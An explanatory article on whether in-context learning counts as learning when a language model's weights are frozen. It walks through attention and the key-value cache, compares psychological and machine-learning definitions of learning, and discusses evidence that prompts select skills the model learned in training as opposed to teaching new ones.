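# Does in-context learning count as learning when a language model's weights are frozen?

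## What changes and what stays fixed when a language model reads a prompt

In-context learning is the improvement of a language model at a task because of material in its input, such as worked examples or corrections, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. The name comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues, which presented OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers still disagree about whether the name fits. Some think the examples only select a skill the model already acquired in training. Others think the network carries out a learning procedure as it processes the text, or that the memory it builds up along the way amounts to a second set of weights. Still others reserve the word "learning" for changes that last after the text is gone. Much of this disagreement depends on what happens to the numbers inside a model when it reads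 a prompt.

### Training and the parameters

A language model assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). To produce a longer text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the result.

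A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Its parameters, also called weights, are the fixed numbers in that chain. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input while the parameters stay the same.

Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are good. At each position in a training text, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next and turns it into a loss, usually by taking the negative logarithm. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Calculus then supplies the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Gradient descent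 moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Developers repeat this update over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. They then train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it behaves like an assistant.

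Developers normally stop updating a model's weights when they release it. Running the model then involves no loss or gradient and leaves the weights unchanged, except with some methods that take gradient steps during use. A model is called frozen when its weights stay fixed in this way.

### Attention

Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. An example in the prompt can therefore affect a later answer only through attention.

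Attention starts by multiplying the current vector of token *t*, written $x_t$, by three matrices of parameters:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

The results are the token's query, key and value. The network compares the query with the key of every token up to and including *t*, using the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up). It divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, because large scores would make training difficult. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token *t* is the average of the values, each counted according to its share. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

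$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ come from the weight file and are the same for every text. The shares, which set how much each token draws on another, are activations that the network computes anew for each text. A mask also prevents each token from drawing on later tokens, so an early token's key and value don't change as the text gets longer.

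### One prompt, step by step

A prompt might contain two English words with their French translations, followed by a third word without one: "sea: mer; bread: pain; milk:". Alone, "milk:" could begin a shopping list or a recipe. After the two translated pairs, a competent model will give "lait" a high probability, using the same parameters it would use to read "milk:" alone.

*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the model's work into a prompt phase, when it processes all the known tokens in parallel, and a generation phase, when it processes one new token at a time. The table shows what happens to the ten tokens in the prompt phase. The steps in its middle two rows repeat at every layer, with different parameters each time.

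| Step | Read from the model file | Computed from this text | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the tokens | A table with one vector per vocabulary item | A starting vector for each of the ten tokens | The system discards it |
| Attention | $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and an output matrix | Queries, keys, values, shares and averages | The system keeps the keys and values and discards the rest |
| Feed-forward part | Two further matrices and their offsets | A revised vector for each token | The system discards it after the next layer has used it |
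| Prediction | A matrix that maps vectors to the vocabulary | A probability for every possible next token | The program picks "lait", adds it to the text and discards the probabilities |

The two French pairs have their effect in the attention row. At the last colon, attention mixes in values from "bread", "pain" and the other earlier tokens, and the layers above compute new keys and values from that mixture. The prompt's three colons all start with the same vector from the vocabulary table, but in the upper layers each has its own key and value because different text precedes it.

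Generation then continues from "lait". The model computes a query, key and value for this one token, adds the key and value to those already stored, and compares the query with all eleven keys. The stored keys and values, called the key-value cache, are activations, but unlike the other activations they stay in memory for later tokens. Some researchers treat them as a kind of weight. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, sort a transformer's quantities in the same way: variables that are discarded after one step, a short-term memory of keys and values that grows with the text, and parameters frozen after training.

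Kwon and colleagues also measured how much memory each of these takes on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor running a model with 13 billion parameters. The parameters filled about 65% of the memory and did not change while the system ran. The cache took close to 30%, and the system allocated parts of it to individual requests and later reclaimed them. Short-lived activations used only a small part of the rest. Each token added 800 kilobytes to the cache of OPT, an older model of the same size, so the ten-token prompt would add about 8 megabytes, compared with about 26 gigabytes of parameters.

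### The session, and how to rebuild it

The context is all the text the model can draw on when it produces the next token: instructions, documents, the user's messages and its own earlier replies. A session is a series of turns in which the context carries forward from one turn to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model itself as a function without memory, f(p) → a, from a prompt to an answer. A chatbot can refer to what the user wrote ten minutes ago because the software around the model puts the earlier conversation back into the next prompt. If the user types "wine:" later in the same session, the two French pairs are still in the context and affect the answer, but in a new session they are absent and have no effect.

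The cache speeds up generation but adds no information. Each key and value depends only on the parameters and the tokens up to that point, so a system can delete the whole cache and recompute it from the text. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* with six models of between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They had each model generate 30 tokens with the cache, then again without it, reprocessing the entire text for every new token. They always took the most probable token, to remove chance. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

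Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, saved a document's cache to disk and later loaded it in place of the document. All 24 tokens of the continuation matched those from a run that processed the document from scratch. These are short tests on small models, but the argument behind them follows from the architecture and does not depend on model size.

Real services depart from this partly because computers round their results, and the rounding can vary with the order of operations. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that traces most of the variation in hosted models' output to server load, which determines how many requests the machine processes together. Compressing the cache has a larger effect. When Zhang stored it at half the usual size, only 16 of 32 tokens matched.

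A model's working state can depend partly on text outside the current prompt if the system reuses cached keys and values from a passage it first processed after different text. *Request Order Matters* (2026) describes how one such tool, CacheBlend, partly corrects for this. At a chosen layer, it compares each stored key with the key that the current prompt would produce, then recomputes the tokens that differ most. The keys and values it doesn't recompute still reflect the earlier text.

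Outside such cases, the parameters and the text (including the tokens the model has produced so far) completely determine the state of a session. The recomputation results establish where the information in a session comes from, but not whether taking it up counts as learning. Anyone with the same starting values, the same data in the same order and the same arithmetic could recompute trained parameters too, and nobody infers from this that training taught the model nothing.

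### What the GPT-3 paper meant by the term

Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning, the usual way of fitting a model to a task, which requires further training on thousands of labelled examples or more. They put the examples in the prompt instead. In their "few-shot" setting, GPT-3 received as many worked examples as would fit in its 2,048-token context, typically 10 to 100, and the definition ruled out any update of the weights. In one test, which required removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and rose more steeply in larger models. They called curves of accuracy against number of examples "learning" curves, with the word in quotation marks, and added that no gradient updates were involved.

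"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses the term "meta-learning" for a process with an outer and an inner loop. The outer loop is training, in which gradient descent gives the parameters a broad set of skills. The inner loop runs inside the model each time it processes a sequence, and the paper calls only this loop "in-context learning". A footnote describes the terms as "agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch during use or recognises patterns from its training.

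The paper returns to the point in its discussion of limitations, placing tasks on a spectrum from those learned on the spot to those learned in training. Brown and colleagues thought the model probably learns to unscramble words or use invented ones on the spot, but must have learned translation in training. By that standard, the two French pairs taught the model no French and at most indicated that the output should be in French. They added that it is not even clear what people learn from scratch and what they draw from earlier examples. When they introduced the now common term "in-context learning", they expressly left open what kind of process it described.

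### Which system, and over what period

Part of the dispute is about what "the model" refers to. The parameter file learns nothing during a session, on any account of learning, because it is bit-for-bit identical before and after. The running model, meaning the parameters together with the cache, changes state when it reads the French pairs and stays changed until the operator frees the memory. The model and its context can also be counted as one system. This larger system contains the same information as the running model, but it can last longer and is easier to move. A user can save a transcript and load it next month, even into a different model, whereas a cache, as Zhang points out, works only with the model that made it.

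Commercial products complicate this further because the software around the model selects what goes into the context. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss systems in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, and call it "a matter for debate" whether the model or the software does the reflecting.

Whether a model appears to learn something new also depends on the period considered. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, observes that the inner loop (learning within a prompt) can have a different learning rate and different biases from the outer loop (training) that produced it. The same problem can be new to the inner loop and familiar to the outer one, so a model may appear in one session to master something it could not do a minute earlier, even though it met many problems of that kind during training.

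The question of whether in-context learning counts as learning has two parts. The first is whether the learner is the parameter file, the running model, or the model together with its context. The second is whether a change within one reply or one session is enough, or whether the change must last after the session ends.

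## Definitions of learning, with and without a change of parameters

Whether a frozen model learns from its context depends partly on the definition of learning, which researchers have never agreed on. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collected more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Most were written with animals or programs in training in mind, so applying them to a language model with fixed weights takes some interpretation. The answer can differ for the parameter file, the running model during a session and the model after its context is cleared.

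### Learning as a change in behaviour

Many psychologists define learning as a change in an animal's behaviour. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner favoured this approach because researchers usually detect learning by watching behaviour anyway, and a behavioural definition spares them from guessing about hidden processes. However, behaviour changes for many reasons. Someone who sprains an ankle walks more slowly, and children can do more as their bodies mature, but hardly anyone would call either change learning.

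In *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (2023), the psychologists Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes count a change in how a system responds to a stimulus as learning only if regularities in the system's environment caused the change. A regularity can be a single stimulus that recurs or two stimuli that occur together. An injury is not a regularity, and neither is one loud bang that makes an animal jump. The definition extends De Houwer's 2013 version, which covered only organisms, to any system, and it distinguishes learning from damaging or programming a system.

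In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer explained that different systems probably store information in different ways, so a definition tied to one kind of storage makes them hard to compare. De Houwer also gave the example of a school of fish whose leader keeps meeting sharks at a wreck. The leader may learn to stay away, and the fish at the back then avoid the wreck by following. The school as a whole has learned to avoid the wreck, even though most of its fish have not. By the same reasoning, a running model could learn while its parameters stay the same.

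The main problem for the functional definition is learning that does not show in behaviour. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, call this the "behavioral silence" problem. Rats that have explored a maze without food find food more quickly once it is put there, so they evidently picked up something while exploring, though their behaviour didn't show it then. A defender of the definition can reply that the exploration did cause the later change in behaviour, and that the delay doesn't matter. But until the change appears, the definition gives an observer no grounds for saying that the rats have learned.

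The same thing happens in a chat when a user mentions a sister called Ana and then asks only about the weather. The cache holds keys and values for the name, but the replies may never reveal it. An experimenter can copy the whole session, ask the copy for the sister's name and carry on with the original, which nobody can do with a rat. It is therefore easier to test a language model than an animal for information that its behaviour has not revealed.

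### Learning as a change inside the system

Barron and colleagues define learning as a change in the system itself and treat behaviour as evidence of it. They propose "a structured updating of system properties based on the processing of new information" as an umbrella concept for all the disciplines they surveyed. This covers silent learning, and it requires neither neurons nor awareness, because they treat experience simply as a source of information. Lövdén and colleagues object that the definition is too broad, because hormones and the genes that control maturation also process information in some sense.

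Older structural definitions were more specific about how experience leaves a trace. In 1911, Edward Thorndike described learning by trial and success as the strengthening of connections between the impression of a situation and the response that worked. Clark Hull (1943) described it as the strengthening of existing reactions or the formation of new connections between receptors and effectors. These definitions give the most direct support to the view that a frozen model cannot learn, because a neural network's weights are its connection strengths. Some regulators make a related distinction between locked systems and systems that keep learning.

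Defining learning as a change of parameters builds one theory of the mechanism into the meaning of the word. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, whom Barron and colleagues quote, contrasts theories in which experience rewires the brain with theories in which the brain computes a representation of the world and acts on it. If learning were rewiring by definition, the second kind of theory would be false before anyone tested it. Lövdén and colleagues use changes in a neural network's connection weights as their example of a definition that risks being too narrow.

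A change of parameters isn't sufficient for learning either. Engineers often round a model's parameters to fewer digits to save memory. This changes most of the parameters and some of the model's answers, but it adds no information from the model's environment.

Scott (1983), in *Learning*, gives a structural definition that does not mention connections: learning is any process by which a system builds a representation of its past interactions with its environment that the system itself can retrieve and interpret. The key-value cache fits this definition closely, since the model builds it from earlier text and reads it back itself.

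### A combined definition

In July 2026, Lövdén and colleagues published a proposal to define learning as "a system's processing of information from its environment" that changes the system's properties. Under their definition, the change must alter both what the system could do and how it reacts to that information.

Each part of the definition addresses an earlier difficulty. The reference to the environment excludes genetically programmed maturation, and the requirement that information be processed excludes injury. Because the definition concerns what a system *could* do, it includes learning that has not yet shown in behavior. The requirement of a changed reaction comes from ordinary usage, in which a person who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently on hearing it again. The definition also omits the word "new", which Barron and colleagues had used, since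 a system can go on learning from repeated exposure to the same information.

A running model appears to meet all of these conditions. After reading "sea: mer", a competent model will give "mer" a higher probability the next time "sea:" comes up. Lövdén and colleagues do not discuss frozen models, and they mention updating connection strengths when they illustrate a learning process. But their definition does not require such updating, and it sets no minimum duration. They leave each discipline to define "information" and "behavior" more exactly, which makes it easier to share a vocabulary but leaves borderline cases open.

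### How long the change must last

Psychology textbooks often add the condition that the change must last. The 2014 edition of Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw's *An Introduction to Brain and Behavior*, as quoted by Barron and colleagues, defines learning as "a relatively permanent change in behavior that results from experience". This condition helps exclude tiredness, passing moods and momentary reactions.

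The requirement that learning be a lasting change is less widely shared than its place in textbooks suggests. Pat Langley and Herbert Simon (1981) require an improvement that is "more or less" irreversible, but Daniel Papaj and Ronald Prokopy, who studied insects, defined learning in 1986 as a *reversible* change in behaviour. Three years later they wrote that one sign of learning is that the change fades when the experience stops.

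"Relatively" is also hard to apply without a scale. Someone who memorises a telephone number and forgets it the next day did learn it. Davies (2017), in *What is Learning?*, goes further and accepts memories that last for seconds. A Venus flytrap closes only if something touches it twice within 20 seconds, so it must retain some trace of the first touch. Davies argues that if psychologists call the brief stores in human minds memory, they should allow the flytrap a little memory too, and therefore a little learning. An hour-long session is easily long enough by that standard, but short compared with the months for which a company may run the same model. There are more developed arguments for requiring permanence, but the textbook wording alone doesn't settle the question.

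### Definitions from machine learning

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives the definition of learning that computer scientists quote most. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a measure of performance P, if its performance on those tasks improves with E. Anyone who claims that a program learns must therefore name all three, which makes the claim testable. For the prompt "sea: mer; bread: pain; milk:", E could be the two translated pairs, T the translation of common nouns into French, and P the share of correct answers. GPT-3's accuracy rises with more examples in the prompt, which fits the definition because Mitchell did not mention weights.

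Scott had already criticised a similar definition by Herbert Simon, who equated learning with any change that lets a system do better the next time. A razor shaves better with a new blade without having learned anything. Conversely, when Scott mentions being born on a Tuesday, readers learn that fact, although it will probably never improve their performance at anything. A third example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which, after training against weak opponents, got better at beating them but worse against strong ones.

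Mitchell's definition handles the checkers program well, because it allows a program to learn one class of tasks while getting worse at another. It handles the razor only if a new blade does not count as "experience", which the definition leaves undefined. The useless fact remains a problem unless the chosen task is to recall it.

Other definitions include what happens inside the program. In a set of course notes, *Machine Learning*, Maclin quotes John McCarthy's 1968 description of learning as "constructing or modifying representations" of what one experiences. In *The Case for Meta-Cognitive Machine Learning*, Loeckx (2017) calls the usual definition behaviourist and argues that finding more probable, efficient and abstract representations is as central to learning as improving performance. On that view, to decide whether a model had learned from a few examples, one would want to know whether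 it had formed a better representation of the task as well as whether its answers had improved.

The probably-approximately-correct (PAC) framework has a different purpose. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. The learner receives random examples of a concept, in proportions that it doesn't know, and in some versions may also ask whether a particular item belongs. It must then produce a program *g* that recognises the concept. In the form now usual, a class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm achieves

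$$\Pr[\text{error}(g) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1-\delta$$

for every concept in the class and every distribution of examples. Here error(*g*) is the probability that *g* misclassifies a new item from the same distribution. "Approximately correct" refers to the small permitted error ε, and "probably" to the small permitted chance δ that the learner happens to draw unrepresentative examples and does worse. The running time may grow only polynomially as the demands become stricter. Valiant used a single number *h* for both, with ε = δ = 1/*h*, and considered programs that sometimes miss a true case but never accept a false one.

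To see how the guarantee works, suppose an urn holds *S* kinds of marbles and someone wants a sample containing every kind except, at most, rare ones that together make up 1% of the urn. Valiant proved that 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) draws are enough, whatever the proportions, where *h* = 100 gives the 1% limit and a success rate above 99%. With 10 kinds, that is about 2,900 draws. A prompt with two examples comes with no such guarantee.

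The PAC framework assesses an algorithm over a whole class of concepts, so one successful prompt cannot establish whether a model meets the definition. The framework does not specify where the learner must store *g*. For a language model, *g* could be the frozen parameters together with the examples in the context, since these assign an answer to each new question. The researcher Adrian de Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the PAC definition.

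Valiant defines learning as acquiring a program without being explicitly programmed, so a teacher must not dictate the program instruction by instruction. Even choosing the examples could amount to dictation, because a planned sequence made up of just two different items, repeated as needed, can spell out any program in binary code. By this standard, the prompt "Translate into French" is close to programming. Examples hand-picked by a user fall somewhere between programming and learning, where Valiant also puts many ordinary forms of teaching.

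### The verdicts

The table applies these definitions to a session in which a frozen model reads worked examples and answers better as a result. In the "context cleared" column, "no" means that no change of the required kind remains, even if the running model learned something earlier.

| Definition | Parameter file | Running model | Context cleared | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Houwer and Hughes | No | Yes, if the examples are part of its past environment | No | Regularities change the response to a stimulus |
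| Barron and colleagues | No | Yes, if the cache is a property of the system | No | Updating of system properties |
| Thorndike and Hull | No | No, unless cached keys and values count as connections | No | Connections become stronger or new ones form |
| Scott | No | Yes | No | The system can retrieve a representation of its past |
| Lövdén and colleagues | No | Yes, on the same condition as for Barron and colleagues | No | Changed potential and changed reactions |
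| Kolb and Whishaw | No | Unclear | No | The change is relatively permanent |
| Davies | No | Yes, to a high degree | No | The system changes its own information in response to experience |
| Mitchell | No | Yes, for tasks on which accuracy rises | No | Performance improves with experience |
| Valiant (PAC) | No | One session cannot show it | No | Low error, with high probability, for every distribution |

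The definitions differ over whether the running model learns, and over how to describe the session afterwards. Someone who follows Barron and colleagues can say that the model learned and the operator then erased the result, while someone who requires learning to be permanent can say that there was no learning to erase. None of the definitions implies that the parameter file learns during the session, or that the model retains anything from it once its context is cleared.

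Davies treats learning as a matter of degree and lists four features that make an event a better or worse example of it: something changes in a system's information, the purpose of the change is more effective action later, the system's experience prompts the change, and the system makes the change itself. When a model reads a prompt, it computes its own keys and values, whereas in ordinary training a separate program adjusts the parameters. Reading a prompt is therefore a better example of learning than training is with respect to the last feature, unless the training program counts as part of the system.

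Davies also judges the science-fiction case of downloading a skill into someone's head to be a poor example of learning, because the person does not make the change themselves. When Zhang loaded a saved cache in place of a document, the model continued as if it had processed the document in that run. By Davies's criterion, the model did not learn during that run, although it gained the result of learning.

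### Do activations count as system properties?

Barron and colleagues and Lövdén and colleagues both refer to a change of "system properties" without listing what qualifies. If every activation qualified, a model would learn whenever it computed anything, and so would a pocket calculator. The requirement that the change affect later reactions excludes most of these cases. A revised vector that the system discards after the next layer has used it can affect the model's reaction to later text only through what the model has stored. Cached keys and values are stored and can affect that reaction, so they fill the role of a changed property in these definitions even though they are activations.

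The parameters of a frozen model, and the program that runs them, have the same dispositions before and after a session, because the parameters fix the same probabilities for every possible text. One could therefore object that the model's properties never change, if a property is a stable disposition, such as the tendency to answer a given prompt in a given way. But the running process does acquire a new disposition, since it now answers "milk:" with "lait".

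Accepting the cache as a property also lets very simple devices count as learners. A hand-held tally counter shows a higher number each time someone presses the button, so it registers something from outside, changes internally and reacts differently to the next identical press. Read literally, the combined definition makes the counter a learner, and so does the functional one, since repetition is a regularity. Davies's requirement of a purpose might exclude the counter. Davies excludes a memory-foam mattress, which adapts to the sleeper, because the dent does not represent anything in ordinary use. So if the running model meets one of the broad definitions, that shows rather little about how sophisticated its learning is.

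### Experience or part of the stimulus?

A functional definition of learning has to separate the current stimulus from the earlier experience that shaped the response. With a rat this is usually easy, because training and testing happen at different times. The prompt "sea: mer; bread: pain; milk:" can be read in two ways. The two word pairs could be the experience and "milk:" the stimulus, or the whole string could be the stimulus. On the second reading, a model that answers "lait" to this prompt and something else to "milk:" alone is only responding differently to two different stimuli, as it would have done before the session.

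Spinal cord researchers faced a similar dispute, because some colleagues doubted that the cord can learn without the brain. According to *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, the argument came to centre on two tests. To count as learning, the effect of training must last, and it must still appear when experimenters test trained and untrained animals under the same conditions. The second test guards against mistaking an effect of the present situation for an effect of past training.

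An equivalent test for a language model would use two copies of it, only one of which has already processed the French pairs. Both copies then receive "milk:". Their different answers are evidence of learning if the test conditions consist only of the incoming tokens, which are the same for both. They are not if the conditions include everything the model can attend to, because only the first copy can attend to the French pairs.

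In a long chat, the user may type the pairs ten minutes before typing "wine:", which seems to favour the first interpretation. But the software could delete the cache between turns and resubmit the entire transcript, so that the pairs and "wine:" arrive together. Qasim and colleagues found that the models they tested produced identical tokens with and without the cache. It would be strange if whether the model had learned depended on a choice about memory management that leaves every answer unchanged. The boundary between experience and stimulus is therefore a poor guide to what the model can do, even though a functional definition needs one.

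Comparing models with people does not remove the difficulty. Taking away a traveller's phrasebook shows whether they have learned some French or are only reading from the book. For a model, the result depends on what counts as the phrasebook. If it is the text of the prompt, someone can delete the text and keep the cache, and the model will still answer in French. If it is the cache, deleting it leaves the model with nothing from the prompt.

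### What evidence could settle

Two researchers could agree about every number in the network and every token it produced and still disagree about whether a session is long enough for a change within it to count as learning, whether the cache is a property of the model, or where the stimulus begins. These disagreements are about how to define learning, so further experiments won't resolve them, but each researcher can state which definition they are using.

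Other disagreements are about facts. De Houwer and Hughes count a change as learning only if a regularity caused it, and experimenters can check which regularity did. Suppose the French words are swapped, so the prompt reads "sea: pain; bread: mer; milk:". If the model is just as likely to answer "lait" as before, the correct pairing contributed nothing, and it was enough that French words followed English ones. The model might still have learned something, such as which language to use, but not how to translate. Barron and colleagues warn against assuming what an animal has learned instead of testing it. Early theorists of conditioning thought that a response transferred to a new stimulus, whereas later researchers concluded that animals learn how the stimuli are related.

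Mitchell's definition raises a similar question, because whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the choice of tasks, T. Accuracy at translating nouns may rise with the number of examples even if the model only gets better at recognising that the user wants French. Applying the PAC definition requires testing whether errors keep falling as examples accumulate, and whether this holds for examples from other distributions.

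The sceptics about the spinal cord could also accept that it responds to relations between events but deny that it forms new associations, on the grounds that training only modifies response tendencies that were already there. Critics of in-context learning similarly argue that prompts only modify tendencies the model acquired in training.

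## The view that a prompt only selects what training taught

A common view is that a language model learns only in training, and a prompt merely determines which skills it uses. Similarly, a receptionist who speaks French and Spanish will switch to French on hearing "bonjour" without learning any new French. People who hold this view accept that examples in a prompt improve a model's answers, but they attribute the improvement to skills that were already in the weights.

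### Task location

OpenAI titled its GPT-3 paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, replied that GPT-3 often does not learn the task from the examples in its prompt. They described the main function of examples as "task location", or finding the right task among those the model learned in training.

Their main argument was about translation, which Brown and colleagues also thought GPT-3 must have learned in training. If so, a prompt that makes the task clear without any examples should work about as well as one with ten.

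They tested this by having GPT-3 translate French into English and scoring the results with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. With OpenAI's prompt format, a version they took to have 13 billion parameters scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. They then tried a plainer prompt, which labelled the French sentence "French" and left a blank after the label "English". With this prompt, the same version scored 33.3 without examples, 27.6 with one and 33.4 with ten. The score fell with one example apparently because the model treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

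The experiment covered a single task. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, in a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat. Translation suits their argument especially well, because a few sentence pairs contain too little vocabulary and grammar to teach a language. But the experiment showed that a clearer request alone can produce an improvement that might otherwise be attributed to examples.

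### The random-label experiment

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran a much broader test, in which many of the examples in the prompt had wrong answers. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and scored each model's answers in two ways. The questions came from 26 datasets and required the models to classify a text or choose among several options. To save money and computing time, they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

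Each model answered with no examples, with 16 correctly labelled examples, and with 16 examples whose labels were picked at random from the permitted ones. With random labels, a review that called a film a waste of two hours might be labelled "positive".

Correct examples generally gave much better results than no examples. Random labels removed little of that gain, lowering scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. But a random label is right half the time when only two are permitted, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the gain from examples in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

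They then varied other features of the examples to find out where the gain came from. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the researchers scored answers in the usual way, by the probability the model assigned to each label given the text. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels instead of pairs, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The examples evidently helped by showing the kind of text to expect, the allowed answers and the format.

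Accuracy hardly rose beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random, whereas in ordinary training it climbs quickly as labelled data are added. We would expect this plateau if the examples only identify the task, since a few are usually enough for that.

Min and colleagues held that whether the model learns during use depends on how learning is defined. Their results suggest that it does not pick up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples. It does adapt to the kind of text, the set of labels and the format, which counts as learning under a broader definition. They also inferred that in-context learning may fail on any task whose input-label relation the model did not pick up in training.

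The experiment gives only weak support for that inference. A model that can already tell a good review from a bad one doesn't need the labels, so the small effect of changing them is poor evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar task. The averages also hide some large effects, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial phrases. Later experiments with flipped labels and invented tasks tested more directly whether models can use a relation they didn't learn in training.

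### Selection as Bayesian inference

A few months before the random-label experiment, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the selection view a mathematical form. The paper starts from the fact that documents tend to be consistent. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that recognizes a biography early will predict the rest better, so training rewards it for inferring such hidden patterns, which Xie and colleagues call concepts.

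A prompt can exploit this ability. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The examples make it likely that the text follows the name-and-nationality pattern, and the model already has the relevant facts. If τ stands for a possible task and *y* for a possible answer, the prediction is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\tau} p(y \mid \tau, \text{prompt})\; p(\tau \mid \text{prompt})$$

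The model averages the predictions that each task would give, weighting each prediction by the task's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the task's prior (its probability before the prompt) multiplied by the probability that the task would have produced this prompt.

For example, suppose a model was trained only on sequences of coloured balls, each sequence drawn with replacement from one of two urns. Urn A supplied 90% of the sequences, and 20% of its balls are red. Urn B supplied the other 10%, and 80% of its balls are red. The two possible tasks are predicting draws from A and predicting draws from B, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1. Each red ball in the prompt is four times as likely under B as under A, so it multiplies the odds of B by four.

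| Red balls in the prompt | Odds of B against A | Probability of B | Predicted chance that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The three examples change the model's prediction a great deal without changing anything it stored in training. The priors are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the proportions of red balls are still one fifth and four fifths. The only new information is the number of red balls in the prompt.

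The calculation also can't raise an urn's probability above zero if its prior is zero, because zero times any number is zero. Suppose the balls come from a third urn that contains only red ones, and the model gives this urn a prior of zero. Even after a thousand red balls in a row, the model would put the chance of another at no more than 0.8, the figure for urn B. If the third urn's prior were instead one in a million, it would become more probable than urn B after 52 red balls.

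Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a predictor of this kind makes the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows without limit. The main difficulty was that prompts don't resemble training documents. For example, "German" rarely comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi" in a biography. Their proof requires each example to carry enough information about the right concept to outweigh the confusion caused by these unusual transitions. The weight of every wrong concept then shrinks exponentially relative to the weight of the right one, as the weight of urn A falls to a quarter with each red ball.

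They also proved that errors fall as individual examples get longer, even when the concepts are too similar for the model to identify the right one with certainty. Both the texts and the labels of the examples therefore carry information about the task, which helps explain the result with random labels. A film review with the wrong label is still evidence that the task concerns film reviews.

The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly, that the right concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the training data, and that the prior covers the whole family. It doesn't cover tasks outside the family, so it can't show that models are unable to learn them. In small experiments with artificial data, in-context learning depended on the training documents having hidden concepts, as the theory predicts. However, larger networks learned better from context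 than smaller ones that predicted the training data equally well, which the theory does not explain.

### Updating on evidence as learning

The same mathematics can support the opposite conclusion, that the model learns from the prompt. In Bayesian statistics, learning from data means using the data to update probabilities, and the urn model does that. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) assume this in *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, where they parenthetically explain implicit Bayesian inference as learning from the context.

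On this reading, training and prompting differ only in degree. Before training, a network with random weights could become a great many different predictors. Training data make some of these more probable than others, and the result serves as the prior for the prompt:

$$p(\tau \mid \text{training}, \text{prompt}) \;\propto\; p(\text{prompt} \mid \tau)\; p(\tau \mid \text{training})$$

Bayes' rule applies in the same way to evidence from training and evidence from the prompt. Training involves far more evidence and usually far more possibilities, and developers keep its results, but a Bayesian would describe both training and in-context learning as inference.

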